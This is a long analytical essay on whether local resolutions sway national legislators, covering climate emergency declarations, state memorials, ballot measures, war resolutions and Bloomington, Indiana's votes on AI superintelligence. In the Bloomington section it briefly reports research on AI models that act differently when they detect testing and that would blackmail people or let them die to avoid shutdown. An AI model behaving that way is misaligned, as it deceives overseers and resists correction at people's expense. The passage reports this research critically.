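An earlier American campaign is the closest thing to a test. On 16 February 2005 the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty on cutting greenhouse gases, took effect without the United States. That day the mayor of Seattle, Greg Nickels, launched the US Mayors Climate Protection Agreement. Its signatories promised to try to cut emissions in their own cities to 7 percent below 1990 levels by 2012, the treaty's target for the United States. They also promised to press their state governments and the federal government to meet that target, and to urge Congress to create a national market in emissions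 permits. More than 1,000 mayors eventually signed.

The United States never ratified Kyoto. In June 2009 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to create a permit market, but the Senate never voted on it. The House vote came more than four years after the mayors began signing and five months after Barack Obama, who had campaigned on a permit market, became president with large Democratic majorities in Congress. His election explains the timing much better than the mayors' signatures do.

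Whether city promises reduced local emissions is a separate question. The economist Adam Millard-Ball studied it in *Do city climate plans reduce emissions?* (2012), using California, where many cities had written climate plans and many had not. Cities with plans had more green buildings, spent more on walking and cycling, and kept more waste out of landfill, where it gives off methane.

After accounting for how much a city's residents cared about the environment, Millard-Ball found little evidence that climate plans had caused cities to take environmental measures. Voters who cared about the environment wanted both a climate plan and bicycle lanes, so the plans mostly recorded what their cities would have done anyway.

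This evidence covers only one state, and Californian cities in the 2000s had less ambitious goals than British councils in 2019. But a formal plan is a stronger commitment than a declaration, so if plans made little difference there, the claim that declarations cut emissions needs good evidence. Simply comparing councils that declared with those that didn't would also mislead, because the ones that declared were probably greener to begin with.

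### The word "emergency"

Campaigners chose the word to make people treat climate change as urgent. Two American experiments suggest that it does not do this by itself.

In 2021 the communication researchers Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart published an experiment in which people read news about climate change that used the term "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The term made almost no difference to readers' emotions, their support for climate policy or their willingness to act. The main exception was that readers found the news somewhat less credible when it used "climate emergency".

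Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues tested five terms on more than 5,000 Americans in 2024. "Climate change" and "global warming" were the most familiar and produced the most concern. "Climate emergency" was less familiar and produced less concern.

These experiments measured how individuals react to a phrase on a screen. A council vote may work differently, because the press is more likely to report that a council has declared an emergency than that it has adopted a climate strategy. Still, the results fit one campaigner's account in the London study, which was that some Conservative councils accepted that they had to do something about climate change but thought the word "emergency" hyperbolic and did not want to join a bandwagon.

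### The rescissions

At least three Australian councils have withdrawn climate emergency declarations, although Ruiz-Campillo and colleagues, citing the geographer Mike Hulme, wrote in 2021 that it was hard to see how a council could do so. Within a year, after local elections, Port Macquarie-Hastings voted 7–2 to withdraw its declaration. According to Climate Emergency Declaration's *UK*, the mayor called the focus on climate a misuse of resources, but the council kept its climate policy and only removed the word "emergency" from the title. In April 2025 Mornington Peninsula, near Melbourne, voted 6–5 to drop both its declaration, which it had passed unanimously in 2019, and the plan that went with it. Coffs Harbour, in New South Wales, rescinded its 2022 declaration in September 2026 (Mahony, *Coffs Harbour council rescinds climate emergency declaration*, 2026).

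In Britain, councils began reversing their declarations after the local elections of May 2025, when Reform UK, a right-wing party that wants to abandon net zero, won control of ten English councils. Durham's new leaders scrapped its declaration on 16 July and declared a "social care emergency" instead. Kent scrapped its declaration on 18 September, with a motion that referred to "the unproven view" that humans are changing the climate.

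Researchers at the London School of Economics studied nine of the ten councils. Their *7 out of 9 reform led councils have scrapped climate targets* reports that seven had dropped their targets and three had rescinded a declaration. The difference may only mean that some of the nine had no declaration to rescind, but it suggests that Reform wanted to remove the targets at least as much as the symbolic declarations.

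Reform won more councils in May 2026, and the rescissions continued. In July, Newcastle-under-Lyme withdrew its 2019 declaration and its promise of net zero by 2030. Its leader, Jonathan Gullis, said the council would not spend money on "virtue signalling when bins need collecting" (Lepone (2026), in *Council calls off climate emergency declaration*). Local Government Lawyer reported that Havering, which was one of the four London boroughs that refused to declare an emergency in 2019 but later declared one, was due to vote on rescinding its declaration later that month.

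North Northamptonshire's council, which Reform also runs, considered a similar motion in September. One backer of the motion said it made no sense to declare an emergency while working towards a target 24 years away. The deputy leader of the Green group replied that the target was 24 years away because Reform had moved it from 2030 to 2050 (Barber, 2026, *Reform council proposes scrapping climate emergency declaration*).

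Politicians on both sides say their approach saves money. Newcastle-under-Lyme's leaders expect to save £6.2 million by abandoning net zero. In Durham, a Liberal Democrat councillor said the climate programme had saved more than £13 million in the previous year, partly through lower energy use.

These reversals are still a small share of the total. The campaign site counted more than 600 British councils with declarations in 2025, covering about 96 percent of the population.

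### Provocation or easy target?

National parties have retreated too. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government delayed its ban on new petrol and diesel cars in September 2023. In October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which a Conservative government had strengthened in 2019. Australia's main opposition parties abandoned their net-zero target the following month.

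If the declarations had provoked the opposition to climate policy, it should have appeared soon after 2019 and been strongest where councils had made them. The first British council to rescind its declaration did so six years later, and only because a new party had won power. The American federal government has turned against climate policy more sharply than Britain's or Australia's, although by Bailey's figures only 12 percent of Americans lived in places that had declared an emergency, compared with 36 percent of Australians.

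Binding measures are a more likely explanation for Sunak's change of course, which came two months after his party unexpectedly held the parliamentary seat of Uxbridge, in west London, by campaigning against the extension of a daily charge on older, more polluting cars. Unlike that charge, a council's emergency declaration does not require anyone to pay anything.

Household budgets probably matter more than either. Paul (2026) reports in *Cop out?* that the cost of living has displaced environmental issues in the minds of British voters and many politicians. Reform's leaflets promised to "scrap net zero to cut your energy bills", although councils have no power to do this. Yet an Ipsos poll in August 2026 found 74 percent still concerned about the climate. Labour Outlook's *Reform Councillors are a loud minority standing on very thin ice* (2026) cites a Friends of the Earth estimate of 71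 percent for Thurrock, where Reform won 45 of the 49 council seats that May. Friends of the Earth campaigns on climate, but its estimate is close to the national figure. Most of these voters evidently chose Reform for other reasons, and the rescission came with the rest of its programme.

So the declarations look more like an easy target than a cause. Rescinding one, like passing one, costs almost nothing, takes one evening and makes the news. The word "emergency" also helped opponents, because councillors who accepted the science could object to the language alone.

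By then, some declarations had led to spending and policies that opponents could cut. Mornington Peninsula had spent about A$11.7 million on climate programmes over three years, and the deputy mayor criticised the A$534,000 spent on an urban forest plan under which no trees had yet been planted. According to Councillor Wiki, a site compiled from council records, Kent's council recorded that rescinding its declaration allowed it to take net-zero targets out of contracts and, by July 2026, to move about £39 million of planned spending elsewhere. Kent's declaration must have had some effect if rescinding it could free that much money, though Reform would probably have tried to cut the spending anyway.

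The campaigns left supporters who were willing to defend the declarations. More than 20 residents asked to speak on the North Northamptonshire motion, and others planned a protest outside the council building. North Northamptonshire's declaration dated from 2021, when Conservatives ran the council, and Geographical notes that some of the declarations Reform has scrapped originally had cross-party support.

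The councils' request for more power has fared worse. In 2025 the Local Government Association, which represents English and Welsh councils, still wanted "statutory backing, sufficient funding and robust support" for climate work. Peters (2026) reports in *LGA shelves statutory climate duty* that the association shelved its work on a legal climate duty for councils in November 2026, after its Reform and Conservative members objected.

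## What studies of many issues show about local signals and national legislators

The freeze, the nuclear-free zones, the votes against GM crops and the climate declarations all grew large enough for people to write about them. Researchers who study many issues also include efforts that made no progress. They mostly count state messages, bills and ballot results, which are much easier to find than town council votes.

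### How many messages, and who sends them

State legislatures sent Congress 4,119 memorials between 1987 and 2006, or about four per state per year. A member of Congress can hardly treat such routine messages as news. Leckrone and Gollob first published the count in *Telegrams to Washington* (2010) and used the memorials to measure which federal issues the states cared about.

Leckrone and Gollob, in *Federalism and the Pennsylvania Legislature*, collected 1,773 resolutions to the federal government that Pennsylvania's legislators introduced between 1979 and 2011. Only 133 were purely ceremonial. Defence was the most common subject, partly because legislators feared that closing military bases would hurt local economies. More than 60 percent of the resolutions supported what the federal government was doing or proposing.

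State legislators' party views explained their requests better than any principle about how Washington and the states should divide power. This limits what Congress can learn from a resolution, since members already know that Democrats in a state capital tend to agree with Democrats in Washington. Leckrone and Gollob explicitly do not argue that the resolutions influenced Congress.

Resolutions are also easier to pass than laws. Callaghan and Karch (2021) report in *Bill Content, Legislative Outcomes, and State-Level Resistance to National Policies* that state legislators introduced about 120,000 bills in 2017 and enacted fewer than one in six, but passed about a third of the more than 13,000 resolutions they introduced on all subjects. The study also compared 2,582 proposals that resisted national policies, such as Obama's health law, with 2,600 that did not. The resisting proposals made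 less progress, and those that defied Washington most openly made the least. Legislatures therefore probably send Congress milder messages than their angriest members would like.

### Whether state attention moves Congress

If state activity affects Washington at all, it should first affect which issues get attention there. Lowery and colleagues tested this in 12 policy areas, including health, education and energy. They counted the bills introduced in all fifty states each year from 1995 to 1999 and compared changes in those counts with changes in the number of congressional hearings on the same subjects.

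Lowery and colleagues found no reliable sign that a rise in state bills was followed a year later by more congressional hearings, which would suggest that states prompted Congress to act. They also found no reliable sign of fewer hearings, which would suggest that Congress left alone the problems states were already handling. State and national attention showed no sign of rising together in the same year, and giving more weight to large states did not change the results.

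This was a weak test, because it had only 36 to 48 data points and left out defence and foreign policy, the subjects of many symbolic resolutions. But the same researchers had found in similar data that congressional hearings did affect which bills state legislators introduced, so their measures could detect influence. The climate declarations showed a similar imbalance, with far more councils declaring after Parliament than before it.

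States do sometimes lead federal policy. Lowery and colleagues cite a 2001 dissertation by Stacey Hunter Hecht, which found that the federal government later adopted nearly 60 percent of the states' welfare experiments between 1978 and 1996. But these were working programmes, so federal officials could see what had happened to the people enrolled in them, whereas a resolution produces no such results.

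### Ballot results and votes in Congress

Legislators learn more from ballot measures than from resolutions. Smith, Huder and Ragusa (2011), in *Shirking the Initiative?*, compared state ballot results on gay marriage, campaign finance and the minimum wage with votes in Congress on related bills, and asked whether members moved towards the position of their own state's voters. They concluded that ballot results can have this effect.

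In LegBranch's *Proposition 19* (2010), one of the researchers explained that a ballot result gives a legislator unusually precise information about what the typical voter in the state or district wants. This leaves less room for "policy shirking", which means voting differently than legislators would if constituents could watch them closely and punish them.

The result is encouraging for campaigners who can get a question onto a ballot, but there are two difficulties. First, many of these measures had legal force, so voters had more reason to think about the consequences than they did with the freeze. Second, it is hard to separate the effect of a ballot result from that of the election on the same day. In November 2006, for example, six states voted to raise their minimum wage, and Congress raised the national one the following May. But the same election had given control of both houses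 to Democrats, who had promised the increase.

Kogan's *When Voters Pull the Trigger* examines a November 2011 referendum in which Ohio voters overturned the Republican legislature's restrictions on collective bargaining by public employees. Kogan compared Republican legislators' votes immediately before and after the referendum, using interest groups' positions to place the votes on a common scale, and found that the legislators became more moderate. They had lost a law they had fought for and had reason to worry about losing their seats. An advisory referendum poses a much weaker threat.

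### Snowballs and pressure valves

A local victory can help or hurt the chances of a wider one, depending partly on the legislature above it. Shipan and Volden tested this with laws on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and the sale of cigarettes outside their original packs. Their data covered all 50 states and cities with more than 50,000 people from 1975 to 2000. For each state and year, they estimated how the share of residents already living under a city law affected the chance that the state would pass its first law of the same kind. They controlled for other influences, including tobacco farming, lobbyists and the laws of neighbouring states.

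Across all the states, city laws had no clear effect on whether a state passed its own law, but neighbouring states' laws had a large effect. In a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a law raised the odds of a new state law by 59 percent.

The average concealed two opposite effects, which appeared when Shipan and Volden separated the states by how professional their legislatures were. Professional legislatures pay more, sit longer and employ more staff. The estimates for restaurant laws show how much this mattered:

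| Annual pay of state legislators | Yearly chance of a state law when no residents had a city law | Yearly chance when half of them did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Less than 2% | More than 16% |

Shipan and Volden argue that full-time legislators have the time and staff to study a city's experience, and the ambition to take a popular idea statewide. Part-time legislators are more likely to decide that the cities have dealt with the problem. The pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half the states, and the snowball effect was clearly stronger in only a small minority.

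Strong lobby groups also helped turn local laws into state ones, though the evidence was clear only for rules on selling cigarettes. Covering another 10 percent of residents with local rules cut the odds of a state law by 56 percent where health groups had little influence, but raised the odds by about 16 percent where health groups were among the ten most powerful lobbies. Shipan and Volden advised campaigners who had worked only in cities to put more money and effort into the state capital, especially where the legislature was part-time.

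Congress is full-time and has a large staff, so by this reasoning it should be closer to the snowball end. Shipan and Volden expected local successes to spread to national policy where national groups were ready to build on them, but they did not test this. A smoking ban also gives other governments more to learn from than a resolution does, because legislators could check whether restaurants had lost customers under a ban but can learn only that a resolution on missiles passed.

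National debate can also discourage states from acting. USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?* describes a later study in which Shipan, Volden and Pamela McCann found that discussion in Congress made some states less likely to pass their own health laws. The effect appeared in states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, perhaps because legislators there hoped Congress would solve the problem. A resolution that gets Congress talking could therefore slow binding state legislation.

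### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's search and surveillance powers, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ann Arbor, Michigan, adopted one of the first resolutions against it in January 2002. Over the next few years, about 400 cities, towns and counties and eight states passed similar measures, usually called Bill of Rights resolutions.

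Ion Bogdan Vasi and David Strang's *Civil Liberty in America* (2009) examines why local resolutions against the USA Patriot Act spread, so it cannot show how Washington responded to them. A few localities went beyond symbolism. Arcata, California, passed an ordinance that set a $57 fine for senior city officials who voluntarily helped federal investigators under the act.

The Bush administration noticed the opposition. In August 2003 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, began a speaking tour to defend the act, much as Reagan's officials had toured the country to argue against the freeze. A month earlier, the House had voted 309–118 to stop funding searches that agents carried out without promptly telling the owner. But the amendment's sponsor, Butch Otter of Idaho, had been one of three House Republicans to vote against the act in 2001, before any town had passed a resolution.

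The record of Senator Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, also a Republican, is better evidence. Alaska's Republican-controlled legislature passed a resolution against parts of the act in May 2003, and Murkowski introduced a bill to limit the act about two months later. In December 2005 she was one of four Republican senators who joined most Democrats in blocking a vote to renew it. This order of events is consistent with the resolution having influenced her, but both she and the legislature may simply have been responding to Alaskans' distrust of the federal government.

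Congress had to return to the subject because sixteen of the act's powers were due to expire. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and added some safeguards, such as letting people who received secret orders for records challenge them in court. The resolutions added to the pressure for these changes, as did lobbying by librarians and civil liberties groups on the left and right. News that the government had been wiretapping without warrants also broke on the morning of the blocked vote in December. Congress did not end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

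### Iraq

Most local resolutions against invading Iraq passed in the five months after Congress authorised the war in October 2002, too late to affect that decision. Chicago's council opposed a unilateral attack 46–1 in January 2003, and New York's followed 31–17 on 12 March, eight days before the invasion began. By the time New York voted, more than 160 localities had passed resolutions, according to Cities for Peace, the campaign that coordinated them.

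Local opponents of the Iraq War tried again once it had become unpopular. In April 2006, 24 of the 32 Wisconsin communities that held referendums on withdrawal voted to bring the troops home. That November, Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election dominated by the war, but in January 2007 President Bush announced that he was sending more than 20,000 additional troops. The Wisconsin referendums had little chance of persuading Bush to withdraw, since even losing Congress had not persuaded him.

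### Gaza

Reuters counted about 70 American cities that had passed resolutions on the war in Gaza by the end of January 2024. At least 48 of them called for a halt to Israel's bombardment, and at least 20 condemned Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Chicago's council tied, and its mayor cast the deciding vote for a ceasefire. Bloomington, Indiana, and other cities followed that spring.

US policy shifted slightly over the same months. The United States vetoed calls for a ceasefire at the UN Security Council in December and February, then allowed one to pass by abstaining on 25 March. But in April Congress approved a package of about $26 billion for Israel and for humanitarian aid. The fighting stopped temporarily in January 2025, after more than a year. Another ceasefire began that October under President Trump, who had little political reason to respond to Democratic city councils.

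Michigan's Democratic primary gave President Biden more to worry about than local resolutions did. On 27 February 2024 more than 100,000 people voted "uncommitted" in the primary, in a state he had won by about 154,000 votes in 2020. Five days later Vice President Kamala Harris called for an immediate ceasefire in Gaza of at least six weeks. Negotiators were already discussing a pause of that length, so the primary probably affected how forcefully she spoke more than what she asked for.

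Of the three campaigns, the one against the PATRIOT Act achieved the most with its resolutions, and it was the only one where Congress had to vote again by a fixed date. It also won over some Republican legislatures, while the votes on Iraq and Gaza came mostly from places where opposition was expected.

### Costly signals

Economists and political scientists use signaling theory to explain why that kind of surprise matters. A signal is an action that reveals something the observer cannot see directly, such as how strongly voters feel. It is most useful when the action is hard enough that people who did not feel strongly would be unlikely to bother. In 1993 the political scientist Susanne Lohmann applied this idea to protest. In her model, leaders look at how many people have taken action, discount the committed activists who would have turned out anyway, and respond to the number of moderates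 who remain.

LaGina Gause extended the argument in *The Advantage of Disadvantage* (2022). Gause compared protests in the early 1990s with votes in Congress and found that legislators were more likely to support protesters with few resources than those with many. Poorer people give up more to protest, so a legislator can infer that they care a great deal.

By this standard, many resolutions are very weak signals, because a council can pass one in a few minutes without any member giving anything up. The seventy volunteers who knocked on doors in Nelson sent a much stronger signal than the officials in Villingen-Schwenningen who thought a climate declaration "would not hurt".

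A local resolution takes little effort to pass, but a legislator can still learn a lot from one, depending on where it comes from. In an invented example, a representative thinks there is a 50 percent chance that voters in the district are seriously worried about some technology. A liberal college town would pass a resolution against it 90 percent of the time if voters across the district were worried and 80 percent of the time if they were not, so a resolution from the town should raise the representative's estimate only to 53 percent. A conservative farming county would pass the same text 20 percent of the time if voters were worried and 2 percent of the time if they were not, so a resolution from the county should raise the estimate from 50 percent to 91 percent.

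By the same arithmetic, the estimate should fall to 33 percent if the college town votes the resolution down, because the town normally supports such things. A rejection by the farming county would barely change the estimate. Campaigners therefore gain little in Washington from winning in an easy place and could lose a fair amount from a defeat there, although it may still be the best place to recruit volunteers.

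Experiments suggest that legislators do not always behave as the theory predicts. Phone calls take little effort, but when Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly assigned Michigan legislators to receive calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill, the calls raised legislators' support for the bill by about 12 percentage points. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people about a tax rebate and sent the district results to a random half of the state's representatives. Those who got the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

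In a later trial, published in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators an online summary of opinion in their own districts. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. The information mattered more to the legislators in New Mexico, perhaps because they were about to vote on the question. None of these trials tested local resolutions.

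### What a trial of resolutions could detect

A campaign with enough money could run such a trial itself. For example, it could pick 200 congressional districts and organise local resolution campaigns in a random half of them. A year later, it could count how many members of Congress in each group had spoken publicly about the issue. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be alike apart from the campaigns.

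The trial would still miss most realistic effects. Suppose 10 of the 100 members in untreated districts speak, and 20 of the 100 in treated districts. The combined rate is 15 percent, so the standard error of the gap (how much it would vary by chance) is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 × (1/100 + 1/100), or about 5 percentage points. The 10-point gap is 1.98 standard errors, just above the 1.96 that researchers usually require as evidence of an effect.

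That calculation describes one lucky result. If the campaigns really do raise the rate to 20 percent, chance will push the observed gap below the threshold about half the time. With 10 percent of untreated members speaking, the odds are roughly as follows:

| True share of treated members who speak | Chance that the trial detects the effect |
|---|---|
| 15% | 19% |
| 20% | 51% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 30% | 95% |

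Researchers usually plan for an 80 percent chance of detection, so the trial could reliably find an effect only if the campaigns raised the rate from 10 to about 25 percent, which would be a remarkably large effect for a set of town votes. An increase from 10 to 15 percent would still be worthwhile, but detecting it would take about 1,370 districts, and the House has only 435 seats.

Failed campaigns make the problem worse. If only half of the local campaigns end in a resolution and the failed ones have no effect, 40 percent of the members whose districts passed a resolution would have to speak for the treated group to reach 25 percent. The trial would also miss any effect of national news coverage, which would reach both treated and untreated districts.

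The organisers could make the trial more sensitive by recording what each member had said beforehand, or by counting each member's statements instead of noting only whether the member had spoken. They could also run the trial with state legislators, of whom there are more than 7,000. That would give them enough districts to detect a modest effect, but state legislators have no vote in Congress.

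## Bloomington, Indiana, and its votes on artificial superintelligence

Bloomington appears to have gone further than any other American city in trying to restrain advanced AI. Since 2023 its council has dropped one symbolic resolution on the subject, passed another, and then passed a binding ban that the mayor vetoed. Councillor Dave Rollo sponsored all three.

### The 2023 resolution

In the summer of 2023, Rollo told his colleagues that he would bring them a resolution on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to the staff memo on Bloomington Common Council's *Resolution 23-13* (2023), the council would have urged officials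 at every level to learn about the risks and asked the federal government to halt AGI development until someone could guarantee the technology's "alignment with human values and well-being". Under the proposal described in the memo, Congress would decide how a moratorium would work, and the city was expected to bear no cost.

Some local people made fun of the idea before the council had the text of a resolution. In *If AI is going to kill us all*, a columnist for the local news site The B Square Bulletin hoped Rollo would ask a chatbot to write it, to save the council's lawyers time, and printed ChatGPT's attempt.

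More serious opposition came on the day of the meeting, 26 July. About six hours beforehand, the council's attorney told members that the university was worried about "potential impacts to technology-related research funding", according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. The university did not specify the impacts, and the vice provost it sent to the meeting did not speak. That afternoon Fernandez (2023), a former mayor who worked for a local business centre, emailed Rollo to ask that the resolution be withdrawn. The city was trying to work more closely with the university's computing school, and Fernandez thought a call for a moratorium would send the school a bad message. Rollo replied that more than 1,800 people, including industry leaders, had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, and asked whether Fernandez disagreed with them.

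Neither the university nor Fernandez explained how a letter to Congress could cause anyone to lose a research grant. They objected that the resolution might well damage Bloomington's reputation with investors and researchers, whereas the usual objection is that such resolutions do nothing.

Councilmember Steve Volan also made the usual objection, doubting that the resolution could influence the state when the state's flagship university opposed it. Another member, Jim Sims, asked how anyone could align a machine with human values when people had been "pretty damn cruel to each other". Nobody on the council seems to have argued that the danger was imaginary. After an hour of discussion, only one colleague, Susan Sandberg, had indicated support, and Rollo withdrew the resolution.

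### What the council passed in June 2026

On 10 June 2026 the council adopted a similar resolution 9–0, without amendments. It passed much more easily than ordinary city business did that evening, when the same nine members split 5–4 over closing Kirkwood Avenue to cars for part of the year (Bloomington Common Council, *Regular Session Memorandum*, 2026).

Volan, Sims, Sandberg and the 2023 president, Sue Sgambelluri, had left the council. The new president, Isak Asare, had helped run a programme on cybersecurity and global policy at the university. Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026) reports that Rollo had also contacted the university's computing school in advance, and it mentions no objection from the university this time. Govly, a site that summarises government meetings, reports that AI safety experts gave presentations before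 the vote.

AI had also advanced a great deal in three years, and many of the events Rollo cited in the new text happened in 2025 or 2026. Any of these changes might have been enough to pass the resolution, and the public record doesn't show which mattered most.

Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has eighteen "whereas" clauses and six short sections:

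| Section | Addressed to | What the council asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elected officials at all levels | Fully understand AI and its hazards, including catastrophic risk |
| 2 | Other local governments | Join Bloomington in raising awareness and developing "shared democratic safeguards" |
| 3 | Federal representatives | Determine how far AGI threatens human existence, and consider whether people could control something much more intelligent than themselves |
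| 4 | Federal representatives | Impose a moratorium on AGI development unless its safety is guaranteed |
| 5 | Federal representatives | Work for international agreements so that other countries follow the same rules |
| 6 | The city clerk | Send copies to the governor, both houses of the state legislature, Indiana's members of Congress and the president |

The resolution required action only from the clerk. The president was to receive a copy, but the council made no specific request of the White House.

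The demand in section 4 is narrower than the one Rollo had withdrawn. The 2023 version would have kept the moratorium in place until AGI's alignment with human well-being was guaranteed, a condition people could argue about indefinitely. The 2026 version required a guarantee that AGI would not "present an extinction risk for humanity". That condition is easier to define, but nobody could honestly guarantee it for a new technology, so a literal reading makes the moratorium permanent. The adopted document contains both conditions, apparently because the council reused the 2023 synopsis without updating it.

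The nuclear freeze was meant to be mutual, but the council asked for a domestic moratorium in one section and for international agreements in the next, without making either depend on the other. A member of Congress who fears that China would keep building AGI could reject section 4 for that reason without denying any of the risks.

### How well the recitals hold up

The council cited a source for almost every factual claim in the "whereas" clauses, which is more than most local resolutions offer, but several claims do not match their sources.

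According to the first recital, an AI company found that "training capabilities" grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2019, doubling every 3.43 months. The source is a 2018 OpenAI post, which cannot have measured growth up to 2019. Growth of 300,000-fold takes about 18 doublings, or a little over five years at 3.43 months each, so growth that began in 2012 would have reached that level in about 2017. The 300,000-fold figure is also for the computing power used in the largest training runs, and a model trained with 300,000 times as much computing power is not 300,000 times as capable.

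The resolution contains two incorrect dates. It gives 20 May 2023 for the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, but the council's footnote gives the correct date of 30 May. It also dates the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence to 22 September 2025, but the institute released it that October, according to Wikipedia's *Superintelligence ban*.

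The next recital contains a more awkward mistake, presenting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, as responding to the 2025 call. He wrote the cited article for *Time* in March 2023, two and a half years earlier, in response to the institute's first letter, and argued that a six-month pause was far too little.

Other recitals are stronger than the evidence behind them. The council wrote that tests had shown AI models "plotting to blackmail or kill their developers", but the headline of the news article it cited is about models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Researchers have found models that would blackmail people, or let them die, to avoid being shut down. However, the best-known results come from experiments in which the AI company Anthropic used fictional executives at fictional companies and designed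 the scenarios to leave the models few other options.

The council also wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, had warned that humanity "will not be able to limit AI's potential". In the 2023 *New York Times* article it cited, Hinton argued that companies should not build larger systems until they knew whether they could control them. That argument leaves open whether AI can be controlled.

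The last recital became the most disputed. The council wrote that on 5 June 2026, five days before the vote, Anthropic had called for a global pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. The council was following the headline of an Agence France-Presse report, and Indiana Public Media repeated the claim in its story on the vote. Andrea Miotti, founder of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, later published a post titled *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. Miotti's objection carries some weight because a campaigner against superintelligence would have had good reason to welcome such a call from a leading AI company.

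The main argument still holds after these corrections. Hundreds of researchers did sign the extinction statement, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. But the recipients of the council's letter have no duty to read it, and a hostile congressional aide could quickly find the wrong dates and dismiss the letter because of them.

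### From a resolution to a ban

On 4 November 2026, five months after the resolution, the council voted 7–0 for Ordinance 2026-29, with two members absent. The binding ordinance prohibited the distribution and deployment of ASI within city limits. The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). Rollo consulted industry experts on the drafting and intended the ban to last only until the state or federal government passed laws on advanced AI.

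The June resolution directed only the clerk to act, although WBIW, a local radio station, described it as directing city officials to analyse the risks of AI. The ordinance was therefore a much bigger step than the station's account suggests.

The resolution was about developing AGI, which a city cannot stop, but the later ordinance was about supplying and using ASI in Bloomington. *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (Sandweiss, 2026) quotes part of the ordinance's definition of ASI as technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" on measures of intelligence and of improving itself autonomously. Rollo told the council on 18 November that such a system did not yet exist but might arrive soon, and that the ban was "emphatically not" about the AI that local companies and the university were using.

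Because the definition has two parts, a chatbot that can outperform people at every mental task but cannot rebuild itself without supervision would seem to be legal in Bloomington. The city has no laboratory to test whether a system meets both parts, so it would have to rely on the company's own description. A company that faced a penalty for selling a superintelligence could call its product something else.

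The first draft worried people who used ordinary AI tools. The council adopted several amendments before the final vote, partly to narrow the ordinance and partly to address this concern, according to *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026).

The penalties could hardly have deterred a large AI company. Indiana law generally limits a city's fines to $2,500 for a first violation of an ordinance and $7,500 for later ones, which any company capable of building a superintelligence could pay indefinitely. Even if companies had obeyed the ordinance, it would not have protected Bloomington's residents from the danger Rollo had in mind, because a system that escaped human control in another state would be just as dangerous to them. Britain's nuclear-free zones had the same limitation.

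The case for the ordinance is instead that it cost the city nothing as long as no one was selling a superintelligence, gave reporters a story, and gave other councils a text to copy. According to WBIW, local leaders hoped it would prompt other cities and higher legislative bodies to adopt similar standards. Symbolic resolutions ordinarily serve these same purposes, and Bloomington already had one.

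### The veto

Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on 19 November that she would not sign the ordinance. Under Indiana law a mayor has ten days to approve or veto an ordinance, and doing neither counts as a veto. WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026) reprints her statement, in which she praised the council for addressing risks that "deserve serious consideration" and raised three objections.

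Her economic objection was the same one that had defeated the 2023 resolution. She feared that an unnecessary barrier would discourage the researchers and entrepreneurs Bloomington wanted to attract. Rollo had tried to answer this the evening before by praising the university's approach to AI. That may have reassured people who heard him, but an investor in another state would probably see only the headline.

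She also asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them, which is her strongest objection. Indiana gives its cities little freedom. According to Bloom Magazine's *How State Government Restricts What City of Bloomington Can Do*, Bloomington cannot set its own minimum wage or introduce a small income tax to pay for more buses. The state legislature could easily cancel a ban on superintelligence, just as it once cancelled the city's plan to annex neighbouring land by adding a section to the state budget at the last minute.

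Finally, Thomson found the possible need to monitor private digital activity "especially troubling", because the city had recently strengthened its protections against government surveillance. The strength of this objection depends on whom the city would pursue. If it acted only against companies that openly offered a superintelligence, it would need to read only their advertising. But if a company offered the system nationwide through a website, the city could prove that someone had used it in Bloomington only by looking at what residents did online.

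Thomson had vetoed symbolic resolutions before, for a different reason. In March 2024 she told the council that she would not sign any on subjects outside city business. The following month she wrote in an email, quoted in Indiana Daily Student's *Bloomington city council overrides mayor’s LEAP pipeline resolution veto* (2024), that she would refuse any measure that "distracts from the mission at hand". On these grounds she vetoed a resolution against a water pipeline elsewhere in Indiana and one calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. The council overrode both vetoes. Supporters of the Gaza resolution packed the chamber on 1 May for the second override, which passed 9–0, the same margin as the original resolution, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington council overrides mayor’s veto of resolution on Gaza*.

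| Date | Measure | Council's vote | Mayor's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Resolution on AGI | None | None needed | Rollo withdrew it |
| March 2024 | Resolution against the pipeline | 5 in favour, 4 abstaining | Veto | Council overrode it with 7 votes |
| Spring 2024 | Resolution on Gaza | 9–0 | Veto | Council overrode it 9–0 |
| June 2026 | Resolution on AGI | 9–0 | Apparently signed | In force, with no legal effect |
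| November 2026 | Ordinance against ASI | 7–0 | Veto | Not in force after the veto |

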